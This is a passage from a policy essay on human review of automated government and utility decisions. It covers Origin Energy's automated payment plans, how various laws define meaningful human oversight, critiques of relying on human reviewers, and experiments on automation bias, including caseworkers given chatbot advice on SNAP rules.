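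In November 2023, Ofgem, the British energy regulator, made its rules on forced prepayment meters binding. Before switching a customer to prepayment without consent, a supplier must try to contact them at least ten times and make a welfare visit. The rules forbid forced switching altogether for some households, including those that depend on powered medical equipment. They also cover remote switching, so a supplier can't use a smart meter to avoid the visit.

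### Origin Energy's automated payment plans

Automation can also harm customers well before a shutoff, as it did at Origin Energy, a large Australian energy retailer. Australian rules require retailers to consider what customers in hardship can afford when setting their payment plans. Before disconnecting such a customer, a retailer must also have offered them two plans in the previous 12 months. Origin automated parts of this process between 2018 and 2021. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Origin Energy Electricity Ltd* (2022) describes three practices that broke the rules.

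| What happened | What Origin's system did | Customers affected | Later disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer paid less than 90% of an instalment by four business days after it was due | Cancelled the plan and, if it was the first cancelled in 12 months, started another on the same terms | 87,506 | 43 |
| Energy use rose, and the plan needed a modest increase | Sent a text, then imposed the higher instalments if the customer didn't call within three days | 4,183 | No figure given |
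| Energy use rose, and the plan needed a larger increase | Cancelled the plan if the customer didn't respond to a letter or email within 10 days, even if she was still paying | 11,959 | 23 |

The first practice affected by far the most people. A customer who couldn't afford $60 a fortnight would get a new plan for the same amount, without anyone asking why she had missed the payment. The replacement could also be counted as the second of the two plans that the rules required. The Federal Court of Australia noted that the replacement brought customers closer to losing their place in the hardship programme, and potentially their power.

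Origin admitted the breaches and agreed to a penalty of A$17 million. Of that, A$14.6 million was for the automated practices and the rest was for its treatment of 18 individual customers, some of whom it had wrongly disconnected. The Australian Energy Regulator (2022) called the A$17 million the largest total penalty imposed under the national retail energy rules, and counted more than 90,000 affected customers and more than 100,000 breaches. The senior manager responsible said he had believed the system complied.

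The judgment doesn't establish that the automation caused all 66 later disconnections, and 66 is a small share of 90,000. The wider harm was that people already in financial trouble had to pay instalments without anyone having checked whether they could afford them. None of this required AI, since Origin's system applied fixed thresholds and deadlines, as its designers intended.

Few of the people affected complained through official channels. EWON, the energy and water ombudsman for New South Wales, says it and its South Australian counterpart raised 62 complaints with the regulator, fewer than one for every 1,000 affected customers. Others may have complained to Origin directly. Even so, a safeguard that starts only when a customer objects would have missed most of these cases. The complaints still led the regulator to a fault in the whole system.

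The court ordered Origin to have its staff check every case for three years before disconnecting a customer in hardship. Staff had to confirm that Origin had followed its hardship policy, that the customer had received two payment plan offers and was not keeping to a plan, and that disconnection was a last resort.

### Choosing whom to disconnect

There is little public evidence that utilities use AI to choose which customers to disconnect. California's utilities told their regulator that they start with the customers who have the oldest debts, which only requires sorting a list by date. The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, pointed out that old debt can be a sign of hardship. Utilities could therefore use the same list to decide which customers to offer help first.

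A utility could replace that list with a statistical score, most obviously one that predicts which customers are most likely to pay once they are threatened with a shutoff or lose power. This might bring in more money per shutoff, but some of the people who pay fastest may do so by skipping food or medicine. Black and Hispanic households already lose service more often than others, according to Carley and colleagues, and a model trained on past collections could continue that pattern.

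Checking accounts one at a time would not reveal this, because every customer on the list would owe the money and each shutoff would look justified to the employee who approved it. Someone would have to compare the customers the model selected with those who owed just as much and kept their power.

### When waiting is dangerous

Households also lose power in wildfire safety shutoffs, but because the utility is turning off a line that could start a fire. Utilities in California and some other western states do this in dry, windy weather. In 2018, a worn hook on a Pacific Gas and Electric transmission line broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. If a utility waited for someone to approve the shutoff for each account, it could leave a dangerous line live for hours.

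Some shutoffs happen too fast for a person to review them first. Pacific Gas and Electric has set devices on many of its lines to cut the power within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault. Engineers choose the settings beforehand, and after a safety shutoff, crews inspect the line before the utility turns it back on. When a shutoff is planned, staff can also warn people who rely on medical equipment, and visit the home if nobody answers.

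The reason for acting quickly doesn't apply to unpaid bills. If Halloran's household uses $5 of electricity a day, a week's delay adds $35 to her debt. A utility can afford to wait for a person to check, and it can suspend all shutoffs when its billing system fails.

### Halloran's account

Halloran's utility shutoff is due on Thursday, but her payment plan hasn't been recorded and her husband's medical certificate is in another file. The rules would treat her quite differently if her account showed both.

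| Rule | What it would do for her | Where a person must look |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis Light v. Craft, if a city owns her utility | Her notice would explain how to protest | At her account, if she protests |
| Alaska's contact rule | The utility would write, call and try to visit | At the door, if someone is home |
| California's 2025 decision | She could get her power back within 24 hours of joining a plan | Nowhere new before the shutoff |
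| Britain's prepayment rules | The supplier could not force prepayment on a home that depends on medical equipment | At the home, on a welfare visit |
| The Origin order | Staff would check her payment plans first | At her account, if it is marked as hardship |

Memphis Light does not quite fit Halloran's case because it concerned disputed charges, and she accepts that she owes the money. Her objection would be that she has a payment plan. An employee with authority over the account could still resolve that in one call if she phoned before Thursday.

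The Origin order shows how much the wording of a check can matter when a record is missing. Staff who check whether Halloran is keeping to a payment plan will find no plan and go ahead with the shutoff, but if they must find proof that the utility offered her two plans, they will find none and have to stop. But the order protects only customers in hardship and those who have told Origin that they are struggling to pay. Halloran told her utility last week, though she may not be in the protected group if the call-centre worker recorded nothing.

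Her utility should therefore have a person look at the account before the work order goes out. Software can search all of the company's files for a recent call, a payment or a medical certificate, and put the shutoff on hold if it finds one. An employee who doesn't work in collections can then listen to last week's call, enter the plan and cancel the order. If the search finds nothing, someone should still try to speak to the household before using the remote switch, because a medical certificate might never have reached the utility.

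The main objection is cost. Oncor, in Texas, reported 1.24 million shutoffs in 2024, more than any other investor-owned utility. Spending ten minutes checking each one would take about 207,000 hours, the work of roughly 100 full-time employees. At $80,000 a year per employee, the total would be about $8 million, or a little over $2 per customer. In Texas, the separate retailers that bill customers would have to do much of this work. Visits would cost considerably more, so a utility might limit them to homes that have a medical flag or where nobody answers the phone.

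## What makes a human review meaningful

A human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, training, information and time to change the outcome, and can disagree with the software without being penalized. Ten minutes of an employee's time won't help Halloran if the employee can't cancel the shutoff or never opens the file that holds the medical certificate. Laws and official guidance cover authority and training most fully, and most of them leave out time, which costs the most to provide.

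### What the definitions require

New York's LOADinG Act contained a fairly demanding definition of human review, though the state removed the review duty before it took effect. The version the State Senate passed required "review, oversight and control" of the automated process by people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functionality, were trained to use it, and could approve, deny or modify its decisions. An earlier draft, the New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), required only "review or oversight" by trained people who could alter the decision. Neither text required the reviewer to see the case file or have time to read it, so a well-trained official with full authority might have complied while spending only 40 seconds on each case.

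*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that reviewers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Companies must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness doesn't give a caseworker with too many cases the time to review each one carefully. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, so it allows a benefit to be ended after review by one person.

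Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is stricter about the individual case. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), calls for a trained reviewer who considers the data behind every decision, and has discretion to alter it, before it applies to anyone. Spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions would still have no human involvement. Decisions that meet this standard fall outside the UK's rules on solely automated decisions, which gives agencies a reason to overstate what their reviewers do.

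The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is the most practical of these documents, though it has no legal force. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published it as a self-assessment tool. The checklist's items include a maximum workload per shift, realistic time for each review, and the power to halt the whole system without reprisal.

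| Text | Authority | Training | Evidence | Time | Protection from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2024 act | Approve, deny or modify | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU Article 14 | Override, reverse or stop | Reviewer must be able to understand the system | Reviewer must be able to interpret the output | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| British draft guidance | Discretion to alter | Required | Reviewer considers the data behind the decision | Before the decision applies, with no minimum | Not mentioned |
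| EU institutions' checklist | Override, or halt the system | Includes past failures | Decisions traceable to their grounds | Workload limit and realistic timeframes | No reprisal for halting the system |

### How a review fails

Polish job centres show that reviewers with formal authority to override a decision may be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers could override the result. According to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had too much work and no clear guidance on when to step in.

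If Benning's reviewer can close the case with one click but needs a supervisor's signature to keep it open, she has more power to agree with the system than to disagree. She also needs some authority over the system itself. A worker who finds 30 outdated wage records in a morning should be able to get the closures paused, because colleagues are probably approving closures based on similar records.

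Training has to cover both the software and the programme it serves. In the Basque Country, judges and police use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. EDPS reports that many lacked the training to interpret its scores, and that some followed its recommendations uncritically. EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's past failures, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. For Benning's reviewer, the most useful lesson would be that the wage database runs a few months behind, which a general course on AI wouldn't teach her.

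A reviewer needs access to more evidence than the software used. Benning's reviewer could consider all the data behind the recommendation, as the British draft asks, and still confirm the closure, because the wage record shows the same $2,650. She will find the mistake only if she looks for something the software lacked, such as Benning's account of when the weekend job ended. Rudd's reviewer has an easier task, because the full window opening is on another sheet of the same application. An explanation of the software's reasoning can't replace either piece of evidence, and the EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model look sound.

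When reviewers are short of time, they may use the software's output to decide which cases to examine closely. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examines employers that use automated scores to choose job candidates. In one case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Most of the employers it dealt with had thought their tools merely supported decisions. Similarly, a benefits caseworker might study the borderline files but close the "high risk" ones at a glance, giving the least attention to the people most likely to lose their income.

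The last condition is easy to miss because it can fail even when nobody forbids reviewers to disagree. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but EDPS describes performance targets that rewarded issuing many notices over issuing accurate ones, and many employees processed them without a proper review. EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests first even when those interests were only implied.

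In an American food aid office, the payment error rate could create similar pressure, because it includes overpayments but not wrongful closures. If managers judge staff by that rate, a cautious employee will lean towards closing cases, whatever the training manual recommends. Staff therefore need protection from penalty for ordinary good-faith overrides, including those that turn out to be wrong.

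### A thousand hours for 6,000 cases

Suppose that each month, software recommends closing 6,000 benefit cases at renewal, and the agency has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time, or 10 minutes per case. If a proper review takes 25 minutes, including a look through the file and a phone call, the reviewers can complete only 2,400 cases. Reviewing all 6,000 would take 2,500 hours.

A short formula gives the number of people who wrongly lose their benefits:

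wrongful terminations = cases × machine error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If the software is wrong in 10% of 6,000 monthly cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, 300 households a month would wrongly lose benefits (6,000 × 0.10 × 0.50). This figure leaves out correct closures that reviewers wrongly reverse, which cost the agency money but don't end anyone's benefits.

The agency could spend its hours differently. If a proper 25-minute reading catches 80% of errors, the options look like this:

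| What the reviewers do | Hours needed | Wrongful terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | Almost none | 600 |
| Spend 10 minutes on each case and catch half the errors | 1,000 | 300 |
| Read 2,400 cases properly and approve the other 3,600 unread | 1,000 | 408 |
| Read 2,400 cases properly and keep paying the other 3,600 until someone can read them | 1,000 | 48 so far |
| Read all 6,000 cases properly | 2,500 | 120 |

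Reading some cases carefully and letting the rest through unread is worse than reading them all in a hurry. Even reviewers who made no mistakes in their 2,400 cases would miss the 360 errors in the others. An agency could improve on this by sending the careful reviewers the cases most likely to contain mistakes, but it would first need to identify those cases.

Leaving unread cases open protects people best at first, but the backlog would grow by 3,600 cases a month. About 3,240 of those households would be ineligible, and paying them $300 each for one extra month would cost $972,000. Hiring staff for the additional 1,500 hours would cost much less, about $58,000 at $80,000 a year per worker, although the two costs may fall on different budgets. For SNAP renewals, the agency couldn't leave cases open after the approved period ended.

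Better data would also help. If the agency fixed its wage records and halved the software's error rate, the same hurried reviewers would let through 150 wrongful terminations instead of 300, provided they still caught half of the errors. They might catch a smaller share, because EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. That share is the hardest number in the formula to know, and an agency that hasn't measured it can only guess how many wrongful terminations get through.

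### Designs that make reviewers look

An agency can reduce the software's influence by having the worker read the file and record her own answer before seeing the recommendation. If the two differ, the case goes back for another look. EDPS gives AI-assisted radiology as an example and says that delaying the output can reduce automation bias. But a radiologist already has the image, while a caseworker has to assemble the evidence, so this design needs the full 2,500 hours in the invented example. The review would also be only partly blind if every case in the queue were flagged, because the worker would know before opening a file that the software had flagged it. The agency could mix in some unflagged cases to hide this. There seems to be no evidence on this design from benefits offices.

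A cheaper change is to require written reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for overriding it. EDPS mentions that reviewers may have to explain why they reject an output, which is a sensible record to keep but makes agreement the easier choice. If a worker must write two sentences to keep Benning's case open and none to close it, the form favours closure. Requiring reasons for both decisions removes that difference but, at two minutes per case, would take 200 hours a month, a fifth of the reviewers' time. The most likely problem is that staff will paste a stock phrase into every file, so the form should ask for a specific fact that the software didn't supply, such as what the claimant said on the phone. This design is plausible, but there is little sign that anyone has tested it in benefits work.

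Seeding known errors has a longer history in airport security. Screening machines add images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags at unpredictable intervals, then show whether the screener caught them. EDPS credits this with keeping screeners attentive. A benefits agency could do something similar with invented case files, as long as no real household's payments depended on the exercise. The results would also let the agency estimate the share of errors reviewers catch, for use in the formula. If reviewers caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the estimate would be about 50%, give or take 10 percentage points.

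Reviewers cannot phone the fictional claimant in a planted file. Such files can therefore test whether a reviewer notices a misread payslip, but not easily whether she would discover that Benning had left her job. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. If managers use the scores to discipline individuals, they will undermine the freedom to disagree that they are trying to test.

A second person can also review a sample of decisions. EDPS gives 10% as an example and recommends including different kinds of outcome, so that an agency checks grants as well as refusals. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision, or she may defer to it much as the first reviewer deferred to the software. In the invented example, a 10% sample means 600 cases and takes 250 hours if each case is read properly. It would contain only about 30 of the 300 wrongful terminations, and the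 agency may already have stopped those payments. Sampling therefore protects few individuals, but it is a good way to find a fault that affects many of them, such as a database that is updated late.

The EDPS suggests two independent reviewers for every decision with serious effects, such as withdrawing someone's funds. That would double the cost of review. Two people who see the same incomplete information may make the same mistake, so the money might be better spent on having one reviewer make a phone call.

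### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar, doubts that better instructions to reviewers would solve the problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a journal in 2022) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. The vast majority of the research Green reviewed suggests that people don't provide the protection policymakers expect against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility.

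The second flaw he describes follows from the first. If officials believe that a person will catch the mistakes, they become more willing to adopt a faulty system. When it then harms someone, the vendor and the agency can point to the caseworker who approved the decision. Review can thus lend legitimacy to software that the agency shouldn't have bought. Respondents to a Dutch regulator's consultation similarly warned against shifting responsibility to individual reviewers when the organisation's broader choices cause the errors, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

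Before anyone relies on the software, Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Before adopting the software, officials in the invented example would have to defend 300 wrongful terminations per month or show why the true number would be lower.

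Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to this kind of criticism by examining what would make oversight effective. It treats the purpose of oversight as reducing risk, and groups what helps or hinders a reviewer into the system's design, the person and the working environment. EDPS draws four conditions from that work: a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, the Polish advisers failed because of how their offices treated them, and a better employer could have got better reviews from them. Green can accept much of this and still ask the agency to prove it has met the conditions, but few laws require such proof.

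Another reply is that reviewers don't have to catch everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, describes human oversight as one safety layer in a larger risk management system. In the invented example, catching half the errors keeps 300 eligible households from losing benefits they would have lost without review. But this assumes that the agency would have used the software anyway. If it adopted the software because it was promised human review, the 300 households still wrongly cut off should be compared with the number caseworkers wrongly cut off before, which could be higher or lower. Much of the disagreement with Green depends on which comparison is right, and an agency that recorded its error rate before buying the software could settle it for its own case.

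Newer AI may strengthen his argument. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing in the Age of General-Purpose AI* (2026), a study of policing, calls human oversight incoherent for many of the tasks that agencies now propose to give such systems. It argues that a person can sensibly judge whether a narrow tool's output fits the wider situation, but when AI does the analysis itself, a proper check takes the time and expertise that the agency hoped to save. This seems right for omissions. A hearing officer can check a payslip quoted in a summary by following a link to the document, but must read the file to find out what the summary left out. The argument seems too strong for tasks where checking an answer is much quicker than producing one.

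Green's proposal has weaknesses too. Public approval takes time, which may delay useful tools, and a council can approve a long technical justification without scrutiny as easily as a caseworker can approve a closure. The blank safeguard fields in the federal inventory suggest that some agencies would not take the paperwork seriously. Approval also applies to the system as a whole and can't reveal that one claimant left a weekend job in the spring, so Benning would still need a person to talk to.

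The two approaches are more compatible than the argument makes them seem. EDPS recommends human oversight but would keep out of use any system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, which is close to Green's position. An agency could run a pilot in which no payment stops on the software's recommendation, include known errors, and publish the share that reviewers catch at the workload it plans to give them. Whoever approves the system could then use that measured share in the formula.

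## Automation bias in controlled experiments

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Most early research was on pilots and medical staff. Newer experiments with caseworkers and civil servants suggest that people who work with AI also reject a lot of good advice.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

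Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt from the software. Benning's caseworker would make this error by accepting "reduce or close" even though the file contains a note that the weekend job ended in the spring. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. If Halloran's account shows no medical warning, an employee might approve the shutoff without opening the file that holds the certificate.

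Either error counts as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence available. If Benning's file contained no note and nobody could reach her, closing the case would still be a mistake, but it would not show bias towards the machine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A caseworker who never opens the note may need more time or a better screen, while one who reads it and still believes the database needs to learn how out of date the database can be.

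Automation bias differs from justified trust, selective adherence and algorithm aversion. Trust in software is justified when the software has a good record and no available evidence contradicts its advice, even if that advice is occasionally wrong. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs, such as a stereotype about the claimant. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake to automation bias, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement, often after seeing the machine fail.

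### Why agreement proves little

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, and two reviewers each agree with 900. One reviewer accepts every correct recommendation and rejects all 100 mistakes. The other accepts 810 correct recommendations and 90 wrong ones, about what she would get by accepting 900 at random. Both agree 90% of the time, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether either has automation bias.

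To detect automation bias, researchers need cases with known answers and a measure of how people decide without the advice, because people also make mistakes on their own. They can show the advice to only some participants, or record each participant's answer before showing the advice and see who changes it. To test whether people defer to machines in particular or to anyone who sounds authoritative, they can give everyone the same advice but tell half of them that it came from a human expert.

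*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the switching method with members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy. In an identification task, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment didn't test omission errors.

### The flight simulator experiments

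In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, three-quarters of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. A quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, also measured what people miss when an automated aid gives no alert.

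Eighty students used a basic flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. The other students had only the instruments.

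The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Skitka gives the average results in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
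| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 14 times as many of the unannounced events as those without it, so the aid made them less watchful. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right. New software could similarly improve a benefits agency's average accuracy while leading its staff to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

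The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed almost two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors.

If benefits reviewers caught wrong recommendations at the students' rate of 35%, the hypothetical agency with 6,000 recommended closures a month would wrongly end benefits for about 390 households a month, instead of 300. But the students had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge while operating a joystick with the other hand, so their rate is a poor guide to how often a caseworker reviewing a file would catch an error.

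### Three Dutch studies

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested a decision much closer to government work. Participants in the Netherlands acted as school board members who had to choose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance.

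The researchers told about half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The table gives the share who followed the score by letting the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Participants | Date | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
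|---|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among the public were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. In all three studies, most participants relied on the written evaluation, and none showed extra deference to a machine.

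In the second and third studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for about half of the participants. They analysed only answers from participants of Dutch descent. In the second study, 12.3% followed the score when the teacher had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The gap was no larger for the algorithm than for the consultants, so the algorithm neither removed the prejudice nor clearly worsened it.

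This evidence of selective adherence is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered that prediction in advance, which makes the test easier to defend, but the result was no longer significant when they excluded people who hadn't read the task properly. Among the civil servants, the difference went the other way, with 5% following the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% following it against the one with the Dutch name.

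Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most likely reason is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to flag high-risk claims. Employees then checked those claims by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the individual investigations were discriminatory. Officials wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments, sometimes of tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, weeks before the civil servants took the survey.

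When the survey asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could be chance. This supports the explanation that the scandal led to the civil servants' distrust of the algorithm. Their treatment of the Moroccan-Dutch teacher is harder to explain, because they may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a government-linked panel. The researchers had no survey of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison.

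The results are reassuring about the strong form of automation bias, in which people see contrary evidence and ignore it. They show much less about the weak form, in which people don't look for contrary evidence, because the written evaluation was right beside the score. Participants overruled a supposedly 95% accurate score about nine times in ten, which could also be a mistake, but the exercise had no correct answer to check against.

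### Advice on food aid questions

In the experiment closest to Benning's case, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits between May and July 2025. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer depends on the client's age and disability status.

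Thirty-one caseworkers answered the questions without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each question. Language models had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21. Caseworkers without help got 49% of the questions right, while those with suggestions averaged 70%. Even chatbots that were 53 to 73% accurate raised the score to 57%.

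Those averages don't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. Thirty-five questions had both a correct and a wrong suggestion, so the researchers could compare all three conditions on them.

| Questions | Right answers after a wrong suggestion | Right answers with no suggestion | Right answers after a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |
| 4 easy questions | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
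| 11 medium questions | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| 20 hard questions | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |

Caseworkers gave a wrong answer 81.5% of the time after the chatbot made a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without help got 62% of the same questions wrong, so the wrong suggestions account for about 20 percentage points of the error rate.

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot would have to be right more than 81% of the time on those questions to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On hard questions, it would need to be right only about 17% of the time. Four easy questions are too few to set a precise threshold, but it makes sense that advice does the most harm on questions people can usually answer without it.

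An office might therefore turn the chatbot off for routine questions. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use one for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. The two rules conflict when a question is both hard and consequential, because good advice helps most on such questions but bad advice could cause someone to lose food aid.

The caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall an "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than the wrong suggestions. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the rate didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality, so a manager couldn't use it to judge how accurate the chatbot was. The caseworkers' own estimates of its accuracy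 had almost no relationship to its real accuracy.

The experiment may exaggerate the damage from wrong advice, because the researchers picked the most plausible wrong suggestions they had. State workers who specialise in SNAP might also catch more errors than the participants, who advise applicants on many programmes and don't decide eligibility. One of the researchers works at Nava Labs, and Nava built the chatbot that inspired the study.

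Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. People who checked these cases with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the correct recommendations helped them more than the wrong ones hurt. They generally outperformed both the assistant alone and people without it. Reviewing specific legal requirements may have helped, since these are narrower questions than whether a family should keep its benefits.

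### Results across many experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis updated automatically as new studies appear, combines 1,955 results comparing people who had AI with people who worked alone. On average, those with AI did better by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it.

Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone. In those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, published in 2024, found the same pattern in 106 experiments.

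These averages combine tasks with different results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the earlier meta-analysis as finding that people and AI together tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks but improve in content-creation tasks. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of those 106 experiments used simple classifiers and came before the most advanced language models. *AutoAnalysis* found a similar result, which makes this limitation a weaker reason to dismiss the pattern. But more than 90% of the variation among its results reflects real differences between studies, so the average poorly predicts the result in any one office.

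These figures also can't show how common automation bias is, because accepting the AI's mistakes and rejecting its correct answers both lower the average. They do suggest that adding a reviewer to software that already outperforms an agency's staff could reduce accuracy. The agency would first have to establish that the software does outperform them, and accuracy isn't the only reason to have a person decide.

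### Remedies that researchers have tested

Simply telling people to check the machine has not worked well. In a second experiment that Skitka describes, 144 students did the simulator task alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

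Students who received the lesson about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The order to check, the word "Verify" and a second person had no significant effect, and none of the measures reduced omission errors. This gives some support to the EU AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias, but only where the machine gives a wrong prompt. The experiment is weaker evidence on having two reviewers decide a benefits case independently, because each pair of students shared a screen and one student in each pair also had arithmetic to do.

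Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some professional pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. Some pilots also "remembered" expected warning signs that had not appeared. This is a reason to be wary of explanations that caseworkers write after deciding.

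Making corrections easier looks more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. If Benning's reviewer has to fill in another form to keep her case open, that extra step may lead to more wrongful closures.

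There is less evidence on explanations. Gosciak and colleagues asked the language models to give a rationale with each answer, and caseworkers still followed many of the wrong answers. The experiment had no version without rationales, so it can't show whether the rationales helped or made the mistakes more convincing. The researchers cite earlier work in which people reported more trust in answers with citations, but they have not yet established whether citations also improve caseworkers' accuracy. They found limited evidence in earlier studies that warnings work, and warnings may also make people distrust correct advice. Confidence scores may not help much when the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes.

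Software can also withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduced the overall harm from automation bias among clinicians but caused them to miss more real problems (false negatives). A benefits agency that tried it would need to watch for the same effect, because staff might take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

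### A caseworker with a quota

In these experiments, no real family loses food aid because of a wrong answer, and no supervisor counts how many cases a participant closes. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study took about as long to answer with a suggestion as without one, so accepting it didn't save them much time. In a benefits office, accepting a suggestion to close a case could save the caseworker a ten-minute phone call and put her ahead of her quota.

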